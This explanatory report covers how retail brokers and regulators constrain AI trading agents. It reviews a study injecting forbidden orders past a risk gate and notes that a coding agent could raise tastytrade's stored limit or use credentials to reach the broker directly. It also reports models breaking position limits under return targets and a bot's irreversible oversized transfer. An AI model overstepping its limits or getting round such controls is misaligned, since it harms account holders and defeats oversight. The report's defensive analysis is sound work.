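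Borjigin and colleagues replayed Bitcoin and Ether prices from the exchange Binance for September to November 2025. They mixed forbidden requests, such as excessive leverage or unauthorised assets, with the strategy's normal orders. "Out of scope" means that an action broke the account's written policy:

| Controls | Worst fall | Injected attempts that succeeded | Out-of-scope share of losses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
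| None | 46.4% | 100% | 64.7% |
| Fixed limits | 11.8% | 88.5% | 11.9% |
| SAE's adjustable limits | 3.3% | 76.0% | 2.1% |
| Full SAE | 3.2% | 72.8% | 1.9% |

The worst fall dropped from 46.4% to 3.2% even though 73% of the attempts succeeded, partly because the success rate counts requests while the fall measures money. In one place, the paper defines a successful attempt as one that the gate does not block. If the gate cuts the requested leverage from 5 to 1, the attempt still counts as a success, although it can now do only a fifth of the damage.

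Elsewhere, the paper counts an attempt as successful only if the order that reaches the exchange still breaks a rule. Under that definition, a properly reduced order would not count, and a 73% success rate would mean the gate often failed to apply its own rules. Borjigin and colleagues say the gate limited ambiguous requests more often than it blocked them, which fits the first definition better. They also say some of the remaining successes were requests that the rules formally permitted but that were harmful at the time. Under either definition, the gate mainly made attacks less costly and still let most of them lead to a trade.

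The target was also lenient, since the researchers accepted any gate settings that let through no more than 80% of the attempts. The full gate blocked no legitimate orders, but the paper's usual definition doesn't count a legitimate order as blocked if the gate only shrank it. The gate could therefore have greatly reduced legitimate trading and still recorded zero blocked orders.

Ordinary fixed limits achieved about four-fifths of the reduction in the worst fall. The strategy lost money on average with or without SAE, so any control that made it trade less would have helped. With the full gate, the average loss was about 0.002% every 15 minutes, which would add up to roughly 16% over three months. That is far more than the reported worst fall of 3.2%, so the two figures may not cover the same data.

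Three of the five authors work at the trading firm True Trading. FX News Group's *Ben Bilski’s True AI goes live, raising $30M @ $250M valuation* reports that one of them heads a business that provides trading signals and automated execution for perpetual futures. The authors therefore have a commercial interest in the result, so an independent replay would be useful.

### Refusing an order or shrinking it

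*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the same choice for software trained by trial and error, where filters replace an unsafe action with either a safe default or the closest safe action. For a trading gate, the safe default is usually to do nothing.

Exchanges offer both options for self-trades. According to Cboe's 2019 guide *Match Trade Prevention*, a firm can have the exchange cancel the new order, the resting order or both. It can instead have the exchange cancel the smaller order and reduce the larger one by the same number of shares. With that setting, if an agent has an order to sell 100 shares and submits one to buy 300, the exchange cancels the sell order and leaves an order to buy 200.

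Shrinking an order works well when a smaller order simply means less risk. If an agent mistakenly tries to put 24% of the account in one company, a 20% position probably still fits its plan. Refusing the order would delay a reasonable trade until the agent tried again. If the agent requests a forbidden asset or an account it may not use, no smaller order is acceptable, so the gate has to refuse. Refusal is also safer when there are signs of manipulation, since even a smaller trade could help the attacker.

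The choice is harder when several orders belong to one plan. Wang and Saxena give an example with put options, each of which gives its owner the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price. An agent sells a put that fixes the price at $100 and buys one that fixes it at $95 as protection, collecting a net $1 per share. If the shares become worthless, the agent must buy them for $100 each but can sell them for $95, so it loses at most $400 per pair of contracts. Without the protective put, it could lose $9,900.

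Now suppose the agent plans ten pairs, and the gate has a limit that allows it to buy only five puts. With Wang and Saxena's figures, the possible results are roughly:

| What the gate does | Puts sold | Puts bought | Largest possible loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Passes the whole plan | 10 | 10 | $4,000 |
| Shrinks only the purchase | 10 | 5 | $51,500 |
| Refuses only the purchase | 10 | 0 | $99,000 |
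| Shrinks both orders equally | 5 | 5 | $2,000 |
| Refuses both orders | 0 | 0 | $0 |

Shrinking the purchase makes the plan about 13 times as risky, and refusing it is even worse. The gate therefore has to identify which orders belong together, and either reject the whole plan or reduce every part in proportion. Changing each order separately to its nearest permitted version would still increase the risk, because it would cut the purchase from ten puts to five. The gate should calculate the largest possible loss of the resulting portfolio.

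Live trading agents have already ended up with half-executed plans. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), a six-month record of two fleets of agents, describes a 48-hour period in which the agents opened 35 positions. In 24 cases, a quota error stopped the system from adding the order meant to limit the loss. The paper's main recommendation is a single operation that either opens a position and adds its protection together or does neither.

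Market conditions can also cause only part of a plan to trade after the gate has approved it. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk in their prediction-market agent by sending approved trades as "fill or kill" orders. According to Cboe Digital's *Supported Order Types*, the exchange cancels such an order unless it trades in full immediately, whereas an "immediate or cancel" order can trade in part.

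Fill or kill protects only one order at a time, so the exchange could still complete the sale of ten puts and cancel the purchase of the other ten. If the broker accepts a combined order for the whole plan, the agent should use it. Otherwise, it should buy the protective puts first. If the sale then fails, the account can lose no more than it paid for those puts.

Shrinking also affects approvals. Any reduction invalidates a bound approval, so the gate should shrink the plan before it asks for one.

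## Agents at retail brokers: which limits the agent cannot change

Retail customers who connect an agent to a broker usually can't build their own gate to check the agent's orders, as a fund manager can, so they depend on the limits that the broker enforces. Several US brokers opened accounts to customers' agents in 2026, including Moomoo in April. Moomoo's US chief executive estimated that agents could account for about 20% of its trading volume by the end of the year, according to a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by the Hindustan Times.

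A retail customer also has no risk department. The same person chooses the strategy, sets the limits and approves the trades, and may want to loosen the limits. The Los Angeles Times article *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* profiles Jake Nesler, a software engineer who built an agent that kept choosing large, stable companies. He repeatedly overrode it because he wanted more risk. His simulated account then gained about 7% in 30 days, with falls of up to 22% in that period.

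### Robinhood's separate account

Robinhood, which has about 27 million customers, launched agentic trading on 27 May. Customers can connect an outside agent, such as Claude, through the Model Context Protocol (Robinhood, 2026). The agent trades in a dedicated account that holds only the money the customer has deposited there. At first it could trade only shares, and it could not sell them short.

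Customers get a notification of every trade, can follow the agent's activity in the app, and can disconnect it at any time. Like the monitoring screen at Knight Capital, these features help only if someone is watching, and even then the customer can react only after the first bad trade.

The separate account works as a hard block because the agent cannot spend money that isn't in it. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can read the positions, balances and order history of all the customer's accounts but can trade only in this one. Wang and Saxena add that Robinhood does not let agents borrow to trade or sell uncovered options, either of which could lose more than the balance. (A sold option is uncovered if the account lacks the shares, cash or offsetting option needed to meet the obligation.) A customer who deposits $5,000 therefore risks roughly that amount. However,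 Wang and Saxena found no limit on position size or concentration within the account that always applies, so the agent could put the whole $5,000 into one company's shares.

At launch, customer approval depended largely on the agent. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, and another that places the order. The agent can place an order without simulating it first, and a customer can tell it to trade without asking for approval.

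Robinhood later added its own approval step. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the company introduced agents that run inside its app on 29 September. Customers can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. Robinhood promises in *Put institutional power to work* that approvals for these agents are on by default. According to Finder, not every customer has approvals for outside agents yet.

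The customer can still turn approvals off, and may soon have more reason to. Robinhood plans to let its in-app agents research and trade continuously, and an agent running overnight is much less useful if every order has to wait for the customer to wake up and approve it.

In July, Robinhood announced that agents could trade options for all its US customers, and it later added crypto. Its documents were inconsistent about which options orders agents could place. Wang and Saxena found that a support article allowed agents only to buy options, while the order tool also listed sales backed by shares or cash, and spreads, which combine several options. Finder reports that agents cannot place orders that combine several options. Customers need a clear answer to know their worst possible loss, because a bought option can lose only its price, while a sold one can lose far more.

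Customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July, according to The Information. By Robinhood's September event, there were about 200,000, and these accounts had traded more than $1.6 billion.

### Five brokers compared

Brokers differ in how much they leave to the agent. The table covers their interfaces for agents, and "uncovered" refers to selling uncovered options:

| Broker | Separate account | Limit on order size | Approval by a person | What the agent can trade |
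|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Required | The money in the account | Default for in-app agents, optional for others | Shares, crypto, options except uncovered |
| Public | Not required | None | None | Includes uncovered options |
| Coinbase | Yes | Set by the customer | Only in a separate advice product | Assets the customer permits |
| tastytrade | Not required | $50,000 by default | Not enforced | Shares, futures, crypto, options including uncovered |
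| Alpaca | Not required | None that always applies | None | Shares, crypto, options except uncovered |

The details for Public and Alpaca come from Wang and Saxena, who read the published code of both servers. Public's server turns the agent's request directly into an order, checking the request's format but not whether the account could meet the obligation if the agent sells an option. Public also offers agents inside its own app, where the customer approves each agent before it starts, according to a comparison of brokers' disclosures in Boston 25 News. That approval covers the agent's strategy but not the individual trades that follow.

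Coinbase's controls come closest to a firm's own gate. Boston 25 News reports that customers can set a limit on capital, a list of permitted assets and a maximum trade size, all within an isolated sub-account. A customer could use these settings to limit an agent to two cryptocurrencies and $200 per trade.

Alpaca's server sends options orders without confirmation, but the brokerage behind it rejects uncovered options for every customer. The brokerage is a good place for this check because the check still applies if the agent contacts the brokerage directly.

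Webull's server code contains caps on the value and quantity of an order, but Wang and Saxena found that options orders are never checked against them. Webull also connects the agent to the customer's main account.

### tastytrade's confirmation token

The broker tastytrade has a more elaborate check. The customer runs its server on their own computer, and the server gives the agent 84 tools, five of which submit or change orders. Before using any of these five, the agent must request a dry run, which tests the order without sending it. According to tastytrade's *MCP Server*, the dry run produces a token that works once, expires after 60 seconds and contains a hash of the order. The agent then submits the real order with the token. Because of the hash, an agent that tests an order for one share cannot use the token to buy a thousand.

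This can prevent some accidents, because the dry run may return a warning that gives the agent a chance to correct the order. But the same agent requests and redeems the token. If it wrongly believes that the limit on a single holding is 30%, it will test an order that breaks the real limit of 20%, receive a token and send the order. The token is as specific as a bound approval, but nobody independent of the agent has approved the order. Citigroup's trader similarly clicked through two confirmations of the same mistake.

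In its launch announcement, tastytrade promised that the account owner would have to confirm every trade, but its technical documentation allows unattended trading and makes the customer responsible for it. tastytrade's *Agent Quickstart*, a guide for agents, requires explicit human approval before trading with real money, but this is a prompt rule. The customer's AI app may also ask permission the first time the agent uses a tool, and the customer can choose to allow that tool from then on.

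The server also refuses any order that would use more than $50,000 of the account's buying power, a limit the customer can change. Ordinary code performs this check, but the limit setting and the broker credentials are both stored on the customer's computer. Coding agents such as Claude Code, which tastytrade supports, can edit files and run commands. Unless the customer restricts it, such an agent might be able to raise the limit or use the credentials to contact the broker directly. To prevent this, the customer would have to keep the setting and the credentials where the agent cannot reach them.

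Wang and Saxena recommend sending the confirmation through a channel the agent does not control. A broker could, for example, send it to the customer's phone, tie it to the exact order and include its own calculation of the largest possible loss.

### Scoring 26 options agents

Wang and Saxena searched GitHub, a website where developers publish code, to find out how common these weaknesses are among agents that trade options. They found 765 projects, of which 215 qualified as options agents or tools for them. Developers created 129 of the 215 in the two weeks around a programming contest on Alpaca's platform, whose rules required options trading. Many of these projects will probably never have users.

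The researchers therefore scored a smaller group of 26 systems. It included all eight broker interfaces and both academic systems they had found, as well as all seven open-source projects with at least 20 GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity). They added nine less popular projects to cover other designs.

The researchers looked for 18 safeguards in each system's code or documentation. A safeguard got full marks only if something outside the model enforced it. It got partial marks if it was an instruction to the model, an optional setting or a check that the agent could clear by itself, like tastytrade's token. When a system had several configurations, they judged the agent's freedom in the most permissive one.

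| Group | Systems | Can place orders | Can trade without a mandatory human step | Can reach unbounded loss | Enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Broker interfaces | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Popular open-source projects | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Other open-source projects | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Academic systems | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **26** | **22** | **17** | **13** | **10** |

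In the last column, Wang and Saxena also count mandatory approval by a person as a pre-trade limit. The column lists Interactive Brokers and TradeStation, which both require the customer to approve every order, and tastytrade.

The four systems that enforce a maximum loss before entering a trade are Robinhood, Alpaca and two open-source projects with almost no users. Neither Robinhood nor Alpaca is among the three brokers with a full pre-trade limit, so no broker interface has both protections. Both open-source projects do, and each enforces eight of the 18 safeguards outside the model, while no broker interface enforces more than three.

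The researchers picked nine of the 26 systems for their variety, so the totals do not represent the whole market. The figures for brokers are more informative because they cover every interface the researchers found. One person scored the first systems and used a language model to help score the 13 added later, and no second person checked the results. The scores are based on documented designs, so they may miss controls that a broker does not publish. Wang and Saxena found no public report of an actual loss by an autonomous options agent.

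### Why a size limit can miss the risk

In Wang and Saxena's spread example, an agent that sells a put with a $100 strike price can lose at most $400 if it also buys the protective put, and $9,900 if it doesn't. Leaving out the protective put cuts the order from two contracts to one, so the riskier order is more likely to pass a limit on the number of contracts.

A dollar limit on an order can also understate how much the order could lose. When an agent sells an uncovered put, the broker sets aside some of the account's buying power, usually much less than the largest possible loss. If the broker sets aside $2,000 per contract, an order to sell 25 puts would use $50,000 of buying power, just within tastytrade's default cap, but could lose $247,500.

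No amount of money is sure to cover the loss on an uncovered call. A call gives its buyer the right to buy 100 shares at a fixed price. If the agent sells a call with a fixed price of $100 per share without owning the shares, and the share price rises to $300, the account has to pay $30,000 for shares that it must hand over for $10,000. The loss is about $20,000 and grows if the price keeps rising. Four of the 13 systems that can reach unbounded loss have a pre-trade limit, so a limit of the wrong kind does not prevent it.

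Human approval may not help either. Interactive Brokers and TradeStation let a customer with the necessary permissions approve an uncovered sale. Wang and Saxena point out that a spread missing its protective put looks like a routine order that brings in money. To catch the error, the customer would have to notice that the put was missing.

A ban on selling uncovered options removes the unlimited losses. Wang and Saxena calculate that six of the eight broker interfaces would benefit from a separate options permission for agents that excludes uncovered sales. Because the broker enforces the ban, it would apply to every agent on the platform, including badly written ones.

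Large losses are still possible under the ban. An account with $10,000 in cash can sell the $100 put under Alpaca's rules because it could pay for the shares if it had to. If the shares became worthless, the account would lose the same $9,900. The ban ensures that the account has the money to buy the shares, but a customer who wants to risk no more than $500 needs a separate cap on losses.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

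The best-known mistake by a retail agent in 2026 involved a crypto wallet rather than a broker. Nik Pash, who works at OpenAI, built a crypto trading bot called Lobstar Wilde and gave it a wallet with about $50,000 on 20 February. The bot's instructions included the words "make no mistakes". Two days later, a stranger on X asked it for 4 SOL (about $300 in cryptocurrency) to pay for medical treatment. The bot instead sent all 52.4 million of its LOBSTAR tokens.

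Most reports, and the bot's own post, put the value of the transfer at about $250,000, but the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives $441,000. The bot could not reverse the transfer.

According to DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens*, Pash blamed a technical fault that reset the session, after which the bot no longer had a record of its token balance. An X user quoted by HODLFM instead suspected a misplaced decimal point. On that theory, the intended amount was 52,439 tokens, worth roughly what the stranger had asked for, and the bot sent a thousand times as many.

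A cap on the value of a single transfer would have stopped this one in either case. If a program outside the agent had held the wallet's key and refused any transfer above $500, it would have allowed the intended gift but blocked the actual transfer. The program would have needed its own price for the token, and prices of such tokens can be unreliable. A simpler rule that needs no price would refuse to send more than 1% of any holding at once. The intended gift of 52,439 tokens was 0.1% of the holding, but the bot sent all of it. The owner would also need a daily limit, so that the bot could not empty the wallet in small steps.

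Boston 25 News writes that the safeguards brokers offer would not have stopped the bot Lobstar Wilde, because it was not a customer of any of them and nobody had time to react. But a cap does not depend on anyone reacting. A separate account would have made little difference, because the bot already had its own wallet and gave away its entire holding of one token. Robinhood prevents this particular accident by not letting agents transfer crypto.

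### What the broker must check, and who pays

An order from an agent goes through the same legal checks as one that the customer types in. The Market Access Rule, for instance, requires limits on credit, price and size. Under Regulation T, a customer who borrows to buy shares must initially pay at least half the price. A FINRA rule requires a broker's approval before a customer can trade options.

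Approval under the options rule is based on the customer's experience and finances. Wang and Saxena note that it is not based on the software that will place the orders, so an experienced trader's new and untested agent can inherit the trader's permissions. The approval itself may also be weak. In 2021, FINRA found that Robinhood had used "option account approval bots" with little supervision by qualified staff.

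Suppose a customer tells an agent to put $500 into a volatile stock, and the agent buys $5,000 worth. The account has the cash, the order is far too small to disturb the market, and buying shares requires no options approval. The order passes every check because none of them compares it with the customer's instructions. If a trade looks wrong, Robinhood offers to compare it with what the customer asked for, but only afterwards, to help resolve a dispute.

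Insurance does not cover the loss either. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation protects up to $500,000 per customer if a broker fails and assets are missing, but it does not compensate customers for a bad investment or an unintended trade.

Under the brokers' terms, customers bear these losses. Robinhood treats every investment decision by the agent as the customer's own, and says in its disclosures that it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit outside agents. tastytrade holds customers responsible for all orders, including those from unattended systems. Webull accepts no liability for losses from AI-directed decisions, and Public makes the customer responsible for judging whether a strategy is suitable. Coinbase's separate advice product is registered as an investment adviser and needs the customer's approval before it acts, but still leaves customers fully responsible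 for their trading.

One argument for this arrangement is that the customer chooses the agent and writes its instructions, and the broker may not know what either is. But only the broker can enforce a limit on every order that reaches it, and it has less reason to do so if it bears none of the losses. Agents also trade often, which brings trading platforms more business.

These terms do not settle what the law requires of brokers. On 23 June, a group of House Democrats led by Foster and Sherman (2026) sent the SEC 13 questions about agentic trading. They asked whether the SEC had required or recommended any limits on funding, positions or order size, or any procedure for approving trades. They also asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties, such as the duty to act in a customer's best interest when recommending an investment. That question is important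 because Robinhood says it does not recommend these agents, and a duty tied to recommendations may not apply if the broker recommended nothing.

The lawmakers also asked when an AI developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and what liability it would have if its agent traded badly. They asked the SEC to reply by 31 July and to say whether Congress needed to pass new laws. Boston 25 News later reported that no public reply had appeared.

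## FINRA, the FSB and the FCA: what regulators ask of firms that use agents

The questions that House Democrats sent to the SEC in June 2026 were mostly about customers who bring their own agents to a broker. Regulators have given more guidance to financial firms that run agents themselves, mainly from FINRA in the US, the Financial Stability Board internationally and the FCA in the UK. This guidance creates no new binding rules. It recommends human approval or oversight for risky actions, largely leaves firms to decide which actions are risky, and holds them responsible for the results. The binding rules on checking orders are still older ones, such as the US Market Access Rule and RTS 6.

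### FINRA's questions for brokers

In its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, FINRA warns that an AI agent may act without human approval or go beyond what its user intended, and that its decisions can be hard to trace when they follow many steps of reasoning. FINRA suggests that brokers consider where to put a "human in the loop", how to track an agent's actions and access to data, and how to restrict what it can do.

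The report's suggestions create no new legal requirements, but existing rules still apply to a broker that uses an agent. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires supervision reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law. It also requires procedures for a registered principal, a manager who has qualified with FINRA, to review the broker's securities transactions and record the review in writing. A risk agent therefore cannot fill this role. But the review can be selective and can take place after the trade, so it is much weaker than independent approval of every portfolio change.

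### The Financial Stability Board's menu

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters, but its decisions are not legally binding. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft published on 10 June, lists 12 practices from which firms can choose. One is human oversight suited to the importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use of AI. The FSB considers oversight effective only if the people responsible have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene.

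For AI agents, the draft suggests that firms

- define which actions are prohibited and which need human approval;
- require human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value;
- restrict agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment;
- give each agent its own identifier and only the permissions it needs;
- keep an audit trail of its transactions.

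Redpanda's dollar threshold is an example of the second measure. The draft sets no amount, so a firm could choose $10,000 or $10 million.

The FSB also lists six common forms of human oversight. They differ greatly in whether they can stop a bad trade:

| Form of oversight | What people do | What happens to a trading agent's order |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | It waits for approval |
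| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from an AI monitor | It may trade before anyone responds |
| Human-on-the-loop | Check periodically or step in when needed | It trades unless the system holds it for a person |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy the agent has and set its guardrails | It trades unless a guardrail stops it |
| Kill switch | Halt or restrict the system | Later orders stop, but completed trades stand |
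| Contestability | Consider appeals against the AI's decisions | It has usually traded already |

The draft recommends human-in-the-loop oversight where accuracy matters more than speed, such as in approving health insurance claims. It associates human-in-command oversight with highly autonomous systems such as agents. A person in command sets a limit once and doesn't see each order, so the limit has to work without their involvement. If the limit is only a rule in the prompt, the agent can break it while the person believes it is in force.

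The FSB published the final version of its practices on 15 October. It now calls more intensive human oversight critical for higher-risk uses, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. It also asks firms to set clear risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The practices remain voluntary, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) describes them as a toolkit that firms can tailor and that the FSB will update.

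In its draft, the FSB also suggested that firms adapt human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It dropped this idea from the final version and instead warned that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

Comparing an agent to an employee has some value, since a firm should give an agent an identity, limited permissions and a supervisor, as it would a new trader. But many controls on employees depend on people fearing dismissal or wanting a bonus, and a firm can't assume that an agent will respond to either. A trader's abilities also change slowly, whereas the final report notes that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). For example, a firm might approve an agent that trades shares and later give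 it a tool for selling options. The agent could then cause a kind of loss that nobody considered when approving it, so the firm should review the agent's permissions again before it uses the new tool.

### The FCA's guidance under existing rules

The FCA has chosen to apply its existing rules to AI. It published two texts in autumn 2026 that explain what it expects under those rules.

The first, on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice. It contains 20 short case studies, which the FCA calls illustrative, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The paper creates no new regulatory expectations, as Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains. Firms can apply it in proportion to their use of AI.

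Good practice includes continuous monitoring, trained overseers and a clear way to escalate problems. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* adds that human oversight should be meaningful rather than a formality. The FCA found that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, so staff had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions. Other firms did not adapt their monitoring when their systems changed.

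In a speech on the same day, an FCA official said firms' incident reporting must cover significant AI failures and near-misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). If a trading agent submits a very large forbidden order and the gate blocks it, that could well be a near-miss. A firm that records only completed trades would have no record of the attempt.

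The second text, published on 24 November, is specifically about agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* quotes its central requirement, that firms show that they understand their systems, how much autonomy the systems have and what risks they create. Firms must also understand the controls needed to manage those risks "in real time and in stress situations". Senior managers must take reasonable steps to understand the risks in their areas and provide effective oversight.

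The guidance sets no position limits or approval thresholds. But firms that break the existing rules it is based on face fines, public censure and prosecution, and the FCA can ban individuals from regulated work.

The guidance also covers firms whose customers use agents. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that these firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. A company that offers an agent may need authorisation, depending on what the agent does, even if it calls itself a technology provider.

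Many firms already use agents, though the agents usually don't trade on their own. A Bank of England and FCA survey published on 26 October found that 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that most of these agents supported decisions that people made and carried out. The firms that took part may not represent the whole sector.

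### Does the rule have to be outside the agent?

In their texts on agents, the regulators ask for effective control but do not explicitly require a separate gate. The FSB's draft guidance, for example, calls for firms to define prohibited actions but does not specify where to enforce the prohibition. A firm could write "never put more than 20% in one company" in the agent's prompt and say it had defined a boundary.

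Some of the draft's other suggestions work only if they are enforced outside the agent. A firm cannot restrict an agent's access to a payment system by telling the agent not to use it. Likewise, the system an agent is trying to reach has to enforce the agent's permissions.

The FCA's demand for evidence is another reason to use a gate. A firm that relied on a rule in the prompt would have to show that its agent follows the rule under stress, and a few successful tests would not be enough. All the models that Ling and colleagues tested refused direct requests to exceed a position limit, but some exceeded it when they had a return target. With a gate, the firm can show the FCA the code, the results of tests just below and above the limit, and a log of refused orders. It would still need to show that orders cannot reach the broker by any other route.

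A prompt rule may be adequate when a mistake would do little harm. If an agent only drafts research for an analyst, the analyst can easily correct a missed instruction about which companies to cover. The case for a gate is much stronger once the agent can place orders.

Existing law requires firms to enforce some limits outside the agent, such as the price and size limits in the Market Access Rule and RTS 6. But the example firm's 20% limit and its requirement for independent approval come from its own policy or its agreement with a client, so the firm usually chooses how to enforce them.

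### Can a risk agent give the approval?

Whether a risk agent can give approval in place of a person depends on the type of approval. None of the rules and guidance described here requires a person to approve an ordinary trade in advance if it is within the firm's limits. The firm may use a risk agent for these trades, as STEWARD does, if it can show that its controls are effective.

The FSB's final text refers specifically to human approval for riskier trades, so approval by a risk agent would not meet that recommendation, however accurate the agent was. The draft's wording on large transactions was looser. It suggested "human approval or dual authorisation" without specifying that both authorisers must be people, so a firm might have counted a risk agent as one of the two.

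RTS 6 is stricter because it is law. It requires a designated individual to authorise the override of a blocked order, so a risk agent could help prepare the case, but a person has to make the decision.

The FCA also considers the possibility of trades that nobody approves individually. In July 2026 it published *The Mills Review*, a report on AI in retail finance, which expects financial activity to become continuous and delegated to AI. The review describes five roles that people may have, which TLT summarises in *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*. An "approver" authorises what the AI has prepared, while an "observer" only monitors an AI that acts continuously within agreed limits. The review describes how finance may develop, so it does not permit firms to remove approvals.

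A firm can combine the two kinds of approval by letting a risk agent handle routine trades and sending the rest to a person. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the FSB wants the triggers for human approval to reflect the risks of each use. For the $1,000,000 account in the earlier example, a firm might hold an order for a person if

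- the agent's orders for the day, including this one, exceed $50,000;
- the purchase would take a holding above 15%, although the hard limit is 20%;
- the account has never held this type of asset;
- someone has changed the agent's model, prompt or tools since the last review;
- the risk agent objected to the trade or could not complete its checks.

The proposed purchase of 1,200 shares for $60,000 would meet the first two conditions, since it would take the holding to 18%.

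The gate should itself check whether a trade needs a person's approval, because a mistaken or manipulated agent might not ask for it. If the trade needs approval, the gate should hold the order until it receives a valid one.

The firm also has to be sure that the approver is a real person. The FSB's draft describes a scenario from a British industry group in which criminals use AI agents to get around a firm's controls and create staff accounts. Two such accounts could satisfy a dual authorisation requirement without any employee seeing the transaction. The register of approvers therefore needs as much protection as the limits, and the trading system should not be able to add names to it.

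### What human reviewers catch

A person can know relevant facts that no system has recorded. For example, a client may have told an adviser on the phone that they plan to buy a house next month, which would make a large purchase of volatile shares a bad idea even if it passed every check. A person can also question a strange trade that no rule covers. And people may not share the blind spots of two AI agents that run on the same model.

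Delay does little harm in some kinds of trading. For example, a pension fund that rebalances once a quarter can usually wait an hour for approval. A market maker that changes its quotes every few seconds cannot wait that long, so people have to set its limits in advance and watch for problems.

Agents that work alone for long periods are also less useful if they need frequent approvals. JPMorgan's chief analytics officer has described plans for agents that run for hours, but he thinks longer-running ones are not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI as human oversight*. Watching such an agent does not fully replace approving its actions. The FSB warned in June that agents might depart from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to intervene quickly, as TechCentral's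 *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reports.

A firm may have too many orders to review even when none of them is urgent. Suppose a group of agents proposes 400 trades a day and a proper review takes three minutes. Reviewing them all would take 20 hours, or two and a half people working eight-hour days without a break. If triggers select one trade in 20 for review, the reviews take one hour in total. The firm could then spend longer on each, but it would rely on its fixed limits and risk agent for the other 380 trades.

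**Approval by habit.** People who review a system that is usually right tend to accept its mistakes, which researchers call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the right answer 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

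These percentages show that qualified people can miss errors they would probably have avoided working alone. They do not predict how a risk officer would perform, because reviewing a trade is a different task. Citigroup's trader worked under much simpler conditions, with the total on the screen, and still approved a $196 billion order.

An explanation from the agent may make this worse. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that people answering questions with an AI system's advice were more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong, when the system also gave explanations. An approval screen could therefore show the order and the resulting holdings, then ask for the reviewer's view before displaying the agent's reasons.

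Reviewers are likely to be most useful where they know something the AI does not. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better together on tasks where people alone outperformed the AI. This supports asking a person whether a trade suits a client and leaving code to check whether the holding is below 20%.

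The FSB's draft recommends investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's proposals without changes. But the approval rate alone is weak evidence of whether a reviewer is checking the orders. If only two orders in 1,000 are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of all orders and a reviewer who never looks approves 100%, so the firm would have trouble distinguishing them by their records.

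It could learn more by adding faulty test orders to the queue, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching the broker. If a reviewer approves six of 20, the firm has a rough estimate of how often that person misses this kind of fault. The draft also suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions. The firm could do this partly by counting the test orders each reviewer catches, but a bonus for clearing the queue quickly would encourage careless approval.

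### When an approved trade does harm

Suppose the gate and a risk officer both approve the purchase of 1,200 shares at $50, and the share price then halves. The client loses $30,000 on the new shares, although the order was within the limit and everyone followed the procedure.

An investment can lose money without anyone breaking a rule, and the client normally bears the loss if the trade suited them and the firm managed it properly. However, the FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. A portfolio of 18 volatile technology shares for a cautious retiree could breach that duty even if each holding was within its limit and had a valid approval.

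Under the FCA's November guidance, the regulated firm and its senior managers are responsible for such a breach, whether the firm built the AI system or bought it. The firm may be able to recover money from the supplier under their contract, but it cannot pass its responsibility for compliance to the supplier.

Under the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA can act against a senior manager if the firm broke a requirement in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it, so a bad trade does not automatically make the manager liable. The manager's defence would be much weaker if the firm had never tested the gate, or had ignored reports that reviewers were approving everything. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* predicts that the FCA will clarify how this regime applies to autonomous AI without changing the regime itself.

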